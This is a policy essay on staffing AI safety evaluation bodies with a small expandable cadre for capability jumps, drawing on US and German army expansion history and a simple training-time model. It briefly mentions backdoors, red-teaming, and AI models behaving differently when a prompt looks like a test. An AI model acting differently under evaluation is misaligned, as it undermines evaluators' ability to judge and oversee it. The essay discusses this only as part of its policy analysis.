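# Keeping a small, expandable core of AI safety staff ready for sudden capability jumps

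## What a small expandable safety staff would be

A small expandable safety staff is a permanent team of experts in testing and supervising advanced AI systems, with a plan to grow several times larger within weeks or months when those systems suddenly improve. It is modeled on armies that kept their officers and sergeants in peacetime, with few soldiers under them, and filled the ranks when war came. The permanent leaders and trainers are called a cadre, and the people who bring it up to full strength are called fillers. Governments and AI companies have a similar problem because they need much more expert work at some times than at others, and experts take a long time to find and train.

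The peaks in workload come from capability jumps. A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large and quick enough to outpace existing tests and safeguards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts the 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one, because the two models increased AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. After such a release, the same few people have a few weeks to test the new model, attack its safeguards, replace outdated tests and explain the results to ministers.

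The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for evaluating advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026. It believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". This limits what a larger staff could do, because extra people help only where somebody already knows what they should be doing.

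Days matter in a crisis, but US government hiring typically takes months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues). The Institute for Law & AI, whose researchers co-wrote that study, says even the faster legal routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearance can take longer still. In September 2026, the US cyber-defence agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Once cleared, new staff still have to learn the job.

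### The work in assessing one model

Evaluation is structured testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a network unaided. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. Oversight is the continuing supervision of AI systems in use and of the companies that run them. Evaluation and red-teaming peak around the release of a new model, but a capability jump adds to the work of oversight for as long as the new systems stay in service.

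The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for evaluating advanced AI, does most of its work in the first two of these areas. IFP reviewed the center's duties to estimate their cost, and its account describes what a single assessment involves.

The first job is to design the tests. A good test has to predict what would happen outside the laboratory, and nobody yet knows how to build one for some dangers, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Design needs the longest experience, but a team can do much of it early. IFP reckons that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so engineers can build tests first and move to running them later. If so, a cadre would have useful work in its quiet years. But the estimate looks optimistic for capability jumps, which are by definition rises that existing tests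 fail to capture, so some of the design work will have to be done when the workload peaks.

Running a fixed set of test questions is almost clerical work. But a model's score depends more and more on its scaffolding, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, so evaluators have to experiment until they find the setup that brings out the model's full ability. A newcomer who stops too soon can report that a dangerous model is harmless, and nobody could spot the mistake from the score alone. Practice beforehand should help. The AI Security Institute gives away much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, so outsiders can learn on the same equipment that the permanent staff use.

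Evaluators then read the transcripts. A model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and evaluators read hundreds of pages of this to judge whether the model solved a problem by understanding it or by trying everything, and whether it failed through its own fault or because the question was badly written. This work is easy to divide among many people. Newcomers could probably do most of it after a short course, if an experienced evaluator rereads a sample and settles the doubtful cases.

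Specialist judgement is scarce in a different way. NIST (2025), the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, said the center wanted to recruit cyber experts, biosecurity experts, structural biologists and people who know how to validate measurements, as well as software engineers and AI researchers. Training a biologist takes a decade or more, but there are already plenty of biologists, and one who joins for two months has to learn only the AI side of the work. For this reason, IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments, including Energy and Homeland Security.

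Last, someone has to tell decision-makers what the results mean. IFP complains that American policymakers rarely get briefings, because there are too few experts to give them, and that the briefings they do get are bland. The briefer must know what the tests could have missed, and officials need some reason to believe the briefer. Someone just brought in to expand the staff won't have that knowledge or credibility in their second week.

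Fillers seem suited to reading transcripts and running routine tests, and borrowed experts to specialist judgement, while the core keeps design, scaffolding and briefing. This division is a judgement based on the nature of the tasks, not on measured training times.

### Ways to meet a peak

An organisation that expects peaks can staff for them in four ways.

- It can keep a standing staff, meaning people employed full time at the strength a crisis would require. IFP favours this for CAISI, at a price it puts at up to $84 million a year.
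- It can keep a cadre and add fillers. The best-known advocates are military: John C. Calhoun, as US Secretary of War, put a plan of this kind to Congress in 1820.
- It can enrol a reserve, that is, trained people with other jobs who have agreed to serve when called. O'Brien and colleagues want the United States to set up a national reserve corps of AI experts.
- It can sign contracts with outside firms, either for finished work or for experts on retainer. O'Brien and colleagues favour more of this too, and CAISI already uses outside partners. Through one such partnership the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

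A cadre, a reserve and a set of contracts are all ways to achieve a surge, a rapid and temporary increase in staff or output. They overlap, since the obvious source of a cadre's fillers is a reserve or a contractor. The cadre adds people who know how to put those fillers to work.

Because a cadre depends on a few experienced people, it can fail in two characteristic ways. One is dilution, in which average skill falls because newcomers join faster than experienced people can train them. The other is stripping, which means taking experienced people out of working teams to form new ones. This weakens the old teams just when their work matters most.

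The Institute for Law & AI and its co-authors argue against a standing staff partly because of money. They say several hundred specialists at close to private-sector salaries would cost more than federal budgets can bear, and that pay ceilings would probably forbid such salaries anyway. They add that people at the technological frontier have the most current knowledge and mostly work outside government, and that a permanent team locks in whatever mix of skills seemed right when it was hired. IFP, by contrast, argues that readiness comes from continuously testing every important model, American and foreign, and that a body active only in emergencies will always be surprised.

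The two positions concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues write about crises already in progress, such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted attack, and they say that permanent capacity matters too. IFP writes about knowing what a model can do before anything goes wrong. A capability jump falls between the two. It creates as much work as an emergency, but nobody has been hurt yet, so it may be hard to persuade a minister to call up extra staff.

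A more important disagreement for a cadre is whether the work comes in peaks at all. If important models arrive so often that one assessment runs into the next, demand stays high and calls for a standing staff. The regular workload is certainly rising. CAISI has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office offered UK AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries.

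Two alternatives avoid hiring people. One is to delay the AI systems until the existing staff catch up, which spreads the work out over time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours a version of this and has outlined a plan for what The Straits Times calls a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The other is to use AI systems as staff. Copies of a model need no clearance interview and can start the same day, but somebody must check their work because they may share the faults they are looking for. The British government is already paying for this approach in cyber defence. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" run partly by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

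### How large the evaluating bodies are

CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in November 2025. It has since lost staff and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it still uses the older name. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). IFP gives a figure of about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it includes part of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Either sum supports only a very small organization. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 and leave nothing for computing. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

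The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is several times larger. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year, priority access to public supercomputers, and more than £15 million for research grants. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for it, nearly two years of funding at that rate.

Technical headcounts leave out the people who recruit, pay and manage everyone else. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, the ratio it finds at UK AISI and at METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A body that plans to triple in size at short notice may need more support staff than that, because the workload of recruiters and security officers peaks before that of the evaluators.

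AI companies have far more people than CAISI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and similar companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), safety and security, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Some outsiders, called embedded evaluators, now work alongside them inside the companies, with nearly the same access as employees. Access can matter as much as staff size. IFP notes that CISA, which defends American infrastructure, still could not use Mythos weeks after its release.

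### Three tests for any such scheme

Whether a small core with fillers can work depends on three things, and a plan probably has to get all three right.

An expandable staff needs enough warning time, which runs from the first usable sign of a jump to the moment when the extra capacity must be working. A forecast that nobody acts on is not a usable sign. IFP says that the American government had more than a year's warning that models were nearing a dangerous level of skill in cyberattack, but was still largely unprepared. Frequent releases make it harder to expand in time. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, equated 12 months with three generations of frontier models in a debate reported by Computer Weekly. At that rate, a new generation arrives every four months, and an agency that began ordinary hiring on the day of a release would get its extra staff at about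 the time of the next one.

There seem to be enough fillers, at least in the United States. But most of them work for the companies whose models the evaluators have to judge, or for universities and nonprofits that the same jump would keep busy. An army could call up farmers without competing with the enemy for them, but an AI company facing a new and alarming model will want to keep its safety researchers. A government that borrows them anyway has to ask whether they are loyal to it or to their employer.

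Quiet years threaten the core because budgets shrink when nothing happens and good people leave jobs in which they have little to do. Events in 2026 suggest that busy years are dangerous too. The British government disbanded the department that housed UK AISI, and Tarassenko's remark about 12 months was an estimate of how long the department's successor would take to settle down. In the United States, ABC News reported in November that CAISI's new director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the center had stopped publishing its research. The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Some observers think that being closer to the president could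 bring the center more money and standing. But three people are a large part of a body with twenty-odd staff, and these three are likely to be among the few who could train anybody new.

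## The arithmetic of expanding an expert staff

### Calhoun's plan of 1820

In 1820 the US House of Representatives asked John C. Calhoun, the Secretary of War, for a plan to cut the army to 6,000 enlisted men. Congress was short of money after the financial panic of 1819, and many members distrusted standing armies. Calhoun proposed cutting almost only privates. He would keep every branch of the staff (the departments that run an army's supply, pay and medical care) and every regiment, battalion and company, with all their officers, but fill the companies to only half strength. The total was 6,316 men, according to Classics of Strategy's *John C. Calhoun, Report on the Reduction of the Army (1820)*. In wartime the army could grow to 11,588 without adding an officer or company. With 288 more officers, it could split the enlarged companies in two and grow past 19,000, three times its peacetime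 size. *The Evolution of U.S. Military Policy from the Constitution to the Present* (Gentile, Karns and colleagues, 2020) gives rounder figures and a higher maximum of more than 25,000.

Calhoun drew his reasoning from the War of 1812, when the government raised new regiments from scratch and officers had to learn their duties at the same time as their men. He called this the "fatal error" of the war. A private could learn quickly from experienced people, but nobody could produce those people in a hurry. Calhoun did not think talent could replace experience, and wrote, "Genius, without much experience, may command, but it cannot go much further." He wanted an army that could expand what it already had when fighting began, with "nothing either to new model or to create."

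Congress cut the army's cost but left out most of the plan. The act of 1821 reduced the army to 6,183 men by abolishing regiments and dismissing officers. According to Gentile and colleagues, Congress accepted enlisted ranks at about half of war strength, but without the full set of officers and the reformed staff that were supposed to make half strength safe. Critics had pointed out that officers were the expensive part of an army, so a plan that kept all of them was an odd way to save money. They were right, and any cadre has the same problem, because the people worth keeping cost the most.

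The army itself continued to favor the idea of an expandable force for another century. According to Stewart's *American Military History, Volume 2*, Congress rejected it in the National Defense Act of 1920 and built the army from three components instead of one expandable one. By then the plan's weak point was scale, because a few thousand regulars could absorb a few thousand recruits but could not supply enough leaders for an army of millions. Simple arithmetic can at least frame the question of how many newcomers one experienced person can absorb, and how fast.

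### A model of training during a crisis

Suppose a team has E experts, each of whom does one expert-month of work per month. When a capability jump happens, each expert takes on r trainees, who need T months to learn the job. Teaching takes a share s of each expert's time. For those T months, the team produces E(1 − s) expert-months of work per month, down from E. Afterwards, if the trainees work as well as their teachers, it produces E(1 + r).

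The team therefore loses E × s × T expert-months to teaching, and then gains E × r a month over what it would have done alone. It needs sT/r months to make up the loss. Counting from the day the trainees arrive, its cumulative output overtakes that of an unexpanded team after

T × (1 + s/r) months.

In a simple hypothetical case, 20 experts each spend half their time for three months training two newcomers. They complete 30 expert-months of work instead of the 60 they would have completed without training anyone. The team then has 60 people and completes 40 more expert-months each month than the original 20 would have, so it makes up the missing 30 in about three weeks. From 3.75 months after training began, the expanded team has done more work in total than the original team would have.

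If a new generation of frontier models arrives every four months, as Lord Tarassenko's remark implies, the expanded team's total output passes what the original staff would have produced alone only about a week before the next generation is due. Over the full four months, the 40 extra people add a net 10 expert-months to the original staff's 80.

Now suppose the crisis and the number of people are the same, but the newcomers are former evaluators who need only a half-month refresher. The expanded team pulls ahead after about 19 days and gains 135 expert-months over four months. The table assumes that each expert spends half their time training two people, and varies only the length of training.

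| Training time | Expanded team pulls ahead after | Net gain after 4 months (expert-months) | Net gain after 12 months (expert-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 19 days | 135 | 455 |
| 1 month | 1.25 months | 110 | 430 |
| 2 months | 2.5 months | 60 | 380 |
| 3 months | 3.75 months | 10 | 330 |
| 6 months | 7.5 months | −40 | 180 |

Training time matters much less over a year than over four months. An agency therefore has time to train beginners if it expects a permanent rise in its workload, but mostly not if it faces a short peak.

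If each trainee takes a quarter of an expert's time, s rises in proportion to r, and the break-even date stays at 3.75 months however many trainees there are. But more trainees mean a larger drop in output during training and a larger gain afterwards. With one trainee each, the 20 experts' output drops to 15 expert-months a month during training and then rises to 40. With four each, the most they have time for, it drops to zero for three months and then rises to 100. An agency choosing r is therefore also choosing how much of its current work to give up while a new and possibly dangerous model is waiting for tests.

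Classroom teaching eases this constraint. If an expert can teach four people in the same half of the week as two, the break-even date falls to about 3.4 months. But it can never come before the training ends, so past a certain point the only real way to improve it is to reduce T. Paul Larson and Andrew Hill, writing about army expansion in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, suggest either teaching people faster or starting with people who already know part of the job. They put some hope in augmented-reality headsets for faster teaching, but spend most of their essay on starting with people who have some of the knowledge. That approach also looks more promising for AI evaluation, because outsiders can already practise on the UK institute's free testing software.

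The timing of the training can matter as much as its length. If an agency starts training three months before the release, it loses routine work and has 60 people ready on the day. If it waits for the release, it loses work on the assessment that prompted the expansion. All of these dates are counted from the trainees' arrival, so three months of hiring would push every break-even date in the table back by three months.

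### Trainee output, errors and coordination

The formula assumes that trainees produce nothing during training and as much as an expert once it ends. In practice, newcomers do some work while they learn. If each produces a quarter of an expert's output during the three months, their work exactly replaces what the teachers have stopped doing, and total output does not dip. A quarter seems plausible for reading transcripts.

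Errors reduce the gain from expanding. Suppose a trained newcomer does half as much work as an expert, and checking each newcomer's work takes a tenth of an expert's time. The 60 people then produce 36 expert-months of work a month instead of 60, and the expanded team pulls ahead after nearly five months. Even this assumes that the checkers catch the mistakes. A false report that a model is harmless is worse than no report, but it still counts as output when work is measured in expert-months.

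Of the problems with adding staff, software managers know coordination best. Fred Brooks, who led development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Some of his reasons are already in the formula: newcomers take time to become useful, and they take up the time of the people who teach them. He added that the number of pairs of people who must keep each other informed grows faster than the team, and that some tasks can't be divided. Brooks called this law an outrageous oversimplification, but twenty years later he still thought it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth", according to *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999). Managers often ignore it. McConnell cites a survey of British software projects that had overrun their schedule or budget by more than 30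 percent. About half of the managers had tried to rescue the projects by adding staff.

The best measurement of the output lost to coordination comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who wrote what. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) compared output per person across 201 GitHub projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, using several measures of how much code had changed. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling a team's size was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per member on average. A team twice the size would therefore do 40 to 56 percent more work, rather than 100 percent more. If the same rate held for growth from 20 people to 60, the 60 would do as much work as 34 to 40 people working at the original team's rate, and the expanded team in the example would pull ahead after four and a half to five months.

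I would be a stretch, though, to carry that rate over to a government laboratory.

Gote and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed code within a 42-week window as a team member, so their large teams include many people who sent in one small fix and left. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) cites research in which a core group wrote up to 90 percent of the code. Some of the fall in the average may therefore reflect who joins large projects rather than how growth affects the people already there. The researchers also compared teams of different sizes instead of adding people to a team and observing what happened.

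Other researchers have found the opposite effect. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* argues that output in open-source projects grows faster than headcount, and *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues that found a similar result for projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Gote and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from poor samples. Only about 1.4 percent of the repositories in their database were original, collaborative projects, and they show that careless choices of data and method can produce a spurious positive effect. Their case is fairly persuasive for large teams, but the evidence is less clear for very small ones, because two of their eight measures put the most productive team size at 7 and 19 people before they adjusted for how the members worked together.

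Commercial evidence is milder than Brooks's law. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, by the project-estimation software company QSM, used the company's own database and found that large teams did not take notably longer than average, but had lower quality and higher costs. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer goes further in Communications of the ACM, arguing that solid evidence going back to Barry Boehm's work contradicts the folk wisdom about adding staff. QSM's result is hardly reassuring for a safety team, because a wrong assessment delivered on time may do more harm than a late one.

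Brooks was also writing about a single project that was already late. One model assessment due in three weeks is very similar, and extra people will probably slow it down. With a queue of ten assessments, newcomers can take on whole assessments without disturbing the people working on the others. Similarly, Gote and colleagues found that team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in output per person, and that developers produced less when more of their work was editing other people's code. An agency that expands should probably give newcomers self-contained work.

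### Cadre expansion against splitting

An organisation can grow around its experts by splitting its working teams and building a new team around each half, or by keeping a cadre of leaders whose job in a crisis is to take in newcomers. Larson and Hill prefer a cadre for an army that is already busy, because a unit that is ready for action loses that readiness when it divides.

The arithmetic alone does not show why. If the 20 experts work in five teams of four, and the agency wants to train 32 newcomers at a quarter of an expert's time each, the training takes the equivalent of eight full-time teachers. The agency could split every team and have all 20 experts spend 40 percent of their time teaching, or it could assign eight experts to teach full time and leave the other 12 undisturbed. Either way, it has the equivalent of 12 full-time experts left for its regular work.

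Twelve experts left undisturbed in three complete teams can probably finish three assessments, while all 20, interrupted and scattered in pairs among people they have just met, may not finish any. But taking eight experts out of working teams to teach still strips those teams, and it closes two of the five. The US Army War College's *The Myths of Army Expansibility* (2014) notes that the army had this problem in the Second World War, when it took cadres from one division to fill another. The study also casts doubt on whether an army that has already shrunk can spare the leaders.

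Calhoun's answer was to have more leaders than peacetime required. In the example, that means employing 28 experts when the daily work needs 20. When the jump comes, the extra eight teach while the other 20 keep working at full output, and three months later the agency has 60 trained people. This costs eight extra senior salaries in every quiet year. An agency that splits its teams instead saves those salaries but gets less work done during the crisis.

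Surplus leaders need work in peacetime. Larson and Hill quote General Hamilton Howze, who led an under-strength unit after the Second World War and called the experience stultifying and depressing. They suggest giving cadre units peacetime missions, as the army does with its Security Force Assistance Brigades, which have the leaders of a combat brigade without most of its soldiers and train allied forces. Calhoun treated peacetime duties such as garrisoning forts as secondary, and his half-empty companies would have been awkward to use in the small frontier fights that made up most of the army's work. An AI evaluation cadre is better placed, because the eight extra experts could design tests, write training material and run exercises. But if this work becomes indispensable, nobody will be able to release them when the jump arrives.

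### How skills fade between call-ups

The whole case for a cadre may rest on the half-month refresher, which is enough only while the fillers remember the job. Suppose fresh experience saves a filler two and a half of the three months of training, and half of this saving disappears with each year away. After one year away, a filler would need 1.75 months of training, and the expanded team would pull ahead after 2.2 months. After two years, the filler would need 2.4 months, and the team would pull ahead after 3. The rate is invented, but any steady loss follows the same pattern. Most of the benefit disappears early, and people trained five years ago need almost as much training as beginners.

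Forgetting is only part of the problem in AI, because the job also changes, and faster than a soldier's rifle does. Someone who last tested a model two years ago may remember everything and still not know the current tools, or how current models behave when a prompt looks like a test. But people who work on AI in their ordinary jobs keep up without government help, and their refresher might cover little more than the agency's procedures and security rules.

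Regular practice is the usual remedy. Larson and Hill propose a reserve whose members serve for 12 or 13 months and then stay on the list for perhaps ten years, with annual training, some distance learning and a modest reward such as a stipend or help with tuition. If 40 fillers each practice for half a month a year, the total is 20 expert-months, as much as the entire permanent team works in one month.

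### A cadre as an option

Larson and Hill compare spare training capacity to a call option, which gives an investor the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. The investor pays a small premium, loses it if the share price stays low, and makes a large profit if the price climbs. For a cadre, the premium is the cost of staying ready, and the payoff is the extra work it can do during a peak.

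In the running example, staying ready to expand might take 44 expert-months a year, which covers two full-time organisers and the fillers' annual practice. Expanding brings a gain of 135 expert-months in a four-month peak, so the preparation is worthwhile if such a peak comes at least once every three years. If an hour of expert work is worth five times as much in a crisis as in a quiet month, one peak in 15 years is enough. Without the annual practice, preparation takes only 24 expert-months a year, but beginners who need three months of training add only 10 expert-months in each peak, so the agency would need more than two peaks a year to break even. A peak that needs 10 extra people brings a quarter of the gain of one that needs 40, but preparing for it still takes two organisers.

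A reserve also loses its cost advantage if peaks are very frequent. Forty additional permanent staff would cost 480 expert-months of pay a year. Calling up 40 fillers for four months costs 160 each time, on top of the annual premium of 44. The reserve therefore costs 204 expert-months with one peak a year, 364 with two and 524 with three. Three peaks would also fill the whole year, so the agency might as well hire permanent staff. This gives a rough threshold for choosing between the large permanent staff that IFP wants and a reserve. IFP is right if every generation of models brings a jump, but a cadre with practised fillers looks better if only one in three or four does.

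The comparison with finance has limits. An investor can enforce an option, but a person lined up to fill a post can decline to come if they have a demanding job. Traders also price options using long records of share prices, and no such record exists for capability jumps. Any estimate of how often jumps happen is therefore a guess, and the option's value depends on that guess more than on anything else in the calculation.

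### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The calculations above all assume that people's work can be added together. That is reasonable for work on transcripts, but much less so for designing a test that nobody yet knows how to build. The calculations also hold the number of experts constant, although AI companies bid hardest for experts during a crisis. If two of the 20 experts left, the example team would lose their work and have room for four fewer trainees.

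The training time, the teaching load and the newcomers' error rate are all assumptions in this model, and modest changes in them move the break-even date from under three weeks to beyond the next AI model release. An evaluation agency could measure all three with little effort by giving recruits and experienced staff the same set of old transcripts to judge each month, recording when their judgements begin to agree, and logging the hours that experts spend teaching. Repeating the exercise with people who left a year ago would also show how fast skills decay.

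## How cadre armies expanded in practice

Three large armies of the twentieth century had to spread a small number of experienced leaders across many units: the American army that reached 8 million in 1945, the German army that Hitler enlarged from 1933, and the Soviet army of the Cold War. Only the Soviet army kept large numbers of half-empty units to be filled when needed, much as Calhoun had wanted. The Americans and Germans mostly created new units and took their leaders from existing ones.

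### How the United States built a division

The US Army expanded and shrank twice in just over thirty years. It had about 75,000 regular soldiers when the country entered the First World War in April 1917, according to the US Army War College (other counts are well above 100,000), and more than 3 million by late 1918. Holcomb (1992), in *The Cadre Division*, reports that by early 1939 it had shrunk to 187,893 soldiers, spread over nine infantry and two cavalry divisions, all incomplete and some with as few as 1,200 men. Six years later it had more than 8 million, over forty times as many.

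Most of the strain came in 1942, when the army roughly doubled its number of divisions and the existing ones had to supply leaders for the new ones. *The Building and Training of Infantry Divisions* (Wiley, 1946) lists 36 divisions formed by the end of 1941, 38 more in 1942 and 17 in 1943.

*The Procurement and Training of Ground Combat Troops* (Palmer, Wiley and Keast, 1991), an official army history, describes how the army built a new division around a cadre. An older "parent" division chose sergeants and specialists two or three months ahead, promoted them into their new jobs and began to train them. The War Department picked the new commander at least 78 days before the division's official start date and sent him to staff college for a month. He reached the camp 37 days before that date, and the rest of the cadre joined him a week later. Together they numbered 172 officers and 1,190 enlisted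 men. Another 452 officers followed, many of them straight from officer schools, and then 13,425 recruits arrived within about two weeks.

The official history describes the 452 officers and 13,425 enlisted men as people who arrived after the cadre. This is probably right, because an inspection report from the same year gives another division's full allowance of officers as 706. The cadre would then have supplied 28 percent of the officers and only 8 percent of the enlisted men, and each cadre member would have had to absorb about ten newcomers. Holcomb instead treats the two figures as totals for the whole division, which would make the cadre 38 percent of the officers.

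Most expert teams could not function at that ratio, but the cadre managed because it did not have to work out what to teach. Headquarters issued a 44-week programme, with 17 weeks for training individuals, 13 for units, and 14 for infantry, artillery and engineers working together. Officers from a higher command tested the division during training, and a unit that failed normally repeated the whole block, sometimes under a new commander. Instructors attended classes at night to review what they would teach the next day.

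Even so, the army learned from experience to use larger cadres. By the autumn of 1942 it was giving each new division a cadre of 216 officers and 1,460 enlisted men, partly because the first new divisions had run short of clerks, typists and mechanics.

Finding cadre members was harder than training them. Holcomb says that the enlisted cadre originally came from the army's training centres, which soon ran out of men to send. There were already too few centres, and some recruits had gone directly to National Guard units that were hardly fit to teach them. Drawing on parent divisions solved the supply problem but gave every commander a reason to hold back his best men. One regimental commander wrote to a friend that he wanted to provide a good cadre but would not send his best officers or sergeants if he could avoid it. Another complained that about half of the cadre he received were castoffs,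 including some men from the guardhouse and a 61-year-old corporal.

General George Marshall, the Chief of Staff, threatened to have headquarters choose the officers if commanders kept treating the choice so casually. Palmer and his colleagues still judge that a very high percentage of the cadres were good, which they find remarkable given the incentives. They may be a little generous because they worked from headquarters' files, but Wiley also interviewed officers in the divisions, and their history also reports the complaints.

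### What stripping cost

The roughly 26 infantry divisions built this way in 1942 took about 35,000 experienced people from older units. The army also took men from divisions still in training to fill unplanned task forces for Europe and the Pacific. In June 1942 the 27 infantry divisions under the training command were short of 4,150 officers and 42,880 men. The 30th Division fell from 12,400 men to 3,000 in two months. An inspector found that the 28th had 440 of its 706 officers, with a quarter of those away on other duties, and that sergeants were leading most of its platoons.

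General Ben Lear, who commanded a field army, begged headquarters to take many people from a few divisions instead of a few people from many. Lesley McNair, the general in charge of training, agreed in principle but said the demands kept changing. By August he had persuaded the War Department to postpone one new division, because he saw no point in "building new units while old ones sit around in a mangled condition".

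In March 1944 McNair worked out how many weeks of retraining a division would need after men were taken from it. He set the maximum loss at all of its privates and 5 percent of its sergeants and corporals, and based the retraining time on the share of that maximum actually taken.

| Share of the maximum taken | Weeks to retrain if trained soldiers fill the gaps | Weeks to retrain if raw recruits fill the gaps |
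|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 32 | 49 |
| 70 percent | 23 | 40 |
| 40 percent | 14 | 31 |
| 20 percent | 8 | 25 |

Raw recruits add 17 weeks in every row, however few there are, because the whole division has to wait for the slowest. A division that replaced a fifth of these soldiers with raw recruits would take longer to recover than one that replaced 70 percent with trained men. The figures also support Lear. With trained replacements, taking a fifth from each of five divisions requires 40 division-weeks of retraining, while emptying one division requires 32. With raw recruits, the totals are 125 and 49 division-weeks.

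The army never got to test these planning figures properly during the war. It issued a retraining programme based on them to 22 divisions, but none completed it. Seventeen infantry divisions lost 78,703 enlisted men to overseas units between April and September 1944, often in small batches. The 69th Division lost 22,235 over its whole time in training, more than its full strength.

The last division to form, the 65th, had the benefit of everything the army had learned, but it was among the least ready to fight. It formed in August 1943, waited until the end of the year for its recruits, and did well in its first tests, but then had to give up about 7,000 men by the end of July 1944. Its commander compared himself to a football coach who has to give away his team just before the season and wire other colleges for players. Some platoons had sixteen leaders in little over a year. When the division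 left for Europe that December, only one infantryman in four had been with it for a year, and its regiments had never practised with their own artillery.

Stripping did the most harm in the middle ranks. By the spring of 1943 the officer schools were producing enough lieutenants, most of whom became good platoon leaders after some experience, but no school could produce a battalion commander in a few months. The general commanding the 84th Division told McNair that his junior officers were splendid technicians, but that majors and lieutenant colonels were the weakest layer in the army. Commanders sometimes preferred to leave vacancies at that level unfilled because the only officers available were ones other divisions wanted to get rid of.

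Newly enlarged headquarters made things worse by producing too much paperwork. The 6th Division issued 49 training memoranda in the first six weeks of 1942, and its artillery was working under 77 sets of instructions. One battalion commander kept six clerks busy day and night, and thought more than 90 percent of the paper was useless. The training command was so busy setting itself up that its officers rarely visited the divisions. McNair eventually forbade most of the paperwork and sent his staff to observe the divisions in person.

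Holcomb reports that divisions were planned to leave for overseas 12 months after they started but took 21 on average, and he mainly blames turnover. The official history supports him on the cause, and a 44-week programme followed by manoeuvres fits a plan of about a year. But departure is a poor measure of readiness, because a trained division might still wait for ships or for an invasion to begin. Holcomb's abstract says that infantry divisions took an average of 16 months to be ready for use, and even the troubled 65th left after a little over 16. A fairer estimate is that shortages and stripping added perhaps a third to the planned time, and the rest of the delay had other causes.

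Among the better new divisions, Palmer and colleagues single out the 85th and 88th, which fought well in Italy. After the war, the country did not maintain the structure. By 1950 the army had 591,000 soldiers, 93 percent below its peak, and that summer it had to fight in Korea with the forces it had. The first American force to meet the North Koreans, about 540 men, retreated with heavy losses within a day. Millions of men with war experience were living in the United States, but they were in civilian jobs, and few belonged to units that could have deployed immediately.

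### Germany's army of leaders

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and banned conscription and reserves. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army until 1926, designed its training around this limit. According to Skinner (2006), in *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, the army trained privates to serve as sergeants and sergeants to serve as officers, so that nearly everyone could move up when the army expanded. Officers also studied the lost war systematically, rewrote their manuals and tested the new methods in summer exercises, using mock tanks because the treaty banned real ones. After Seeckt left, the army built up a hidden reserve by raising the share of enlisted men it discharged each year from 13 to 25 percent.

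This cadre had fourteen years to prepare and still could not keep up with Hitler's demands. The staff planned to grow gradually to 28 divisions, and thought that going further before 1937 would greatly reduce quality. Hitler wanted the 28 by the autumn of 1934. He brought back conscription in May 1935, at first with a one-year term of service. Squeezing two years of training into one exhausted the officers and sergeants, and meant the army would have a trained force for only eight months of the year. Within three months he had lengthened service to two years and raised the target to 35 divisions. By early 1939, according to an American staff study that Holcomb cites, Germany had 90 divisions, compared with the ten the treaty had allowed.

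Promotion from below worked as Seeckt had intended, but it did not produce enough officers. The army recalled retired officers, commissioned policemen and took men from desk jobs. It put senior sergeants in charge of most platoons and in 1937 shortened the course for new officers to two years. It also had to compete with the new air force, the navy and later the armed SS, which took many of the brightest candidates. Recruits' earlier military training in the Hitler Youth and the compulsory labour service helped a good deal, because they arrived fit and used to drill.

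Anyone inside the German army could see that expansion had diluted it. Skinner describes the force that marched into the Rhineland in 1936 as modern in appearance but hopelessly ill-prepared. In Poland in 1939, many soldiers and leaders were hesitant under fire, supplies ran short at critical points, and artillery and aircraft often hit their own side. The army spent the following winter correcting these faults with drills, map exercises and changes to its units. After the victory over France, it found that many newly commissioned officers were still unfit to lead soldiers, and it retrained them before invading the Soviet Union.

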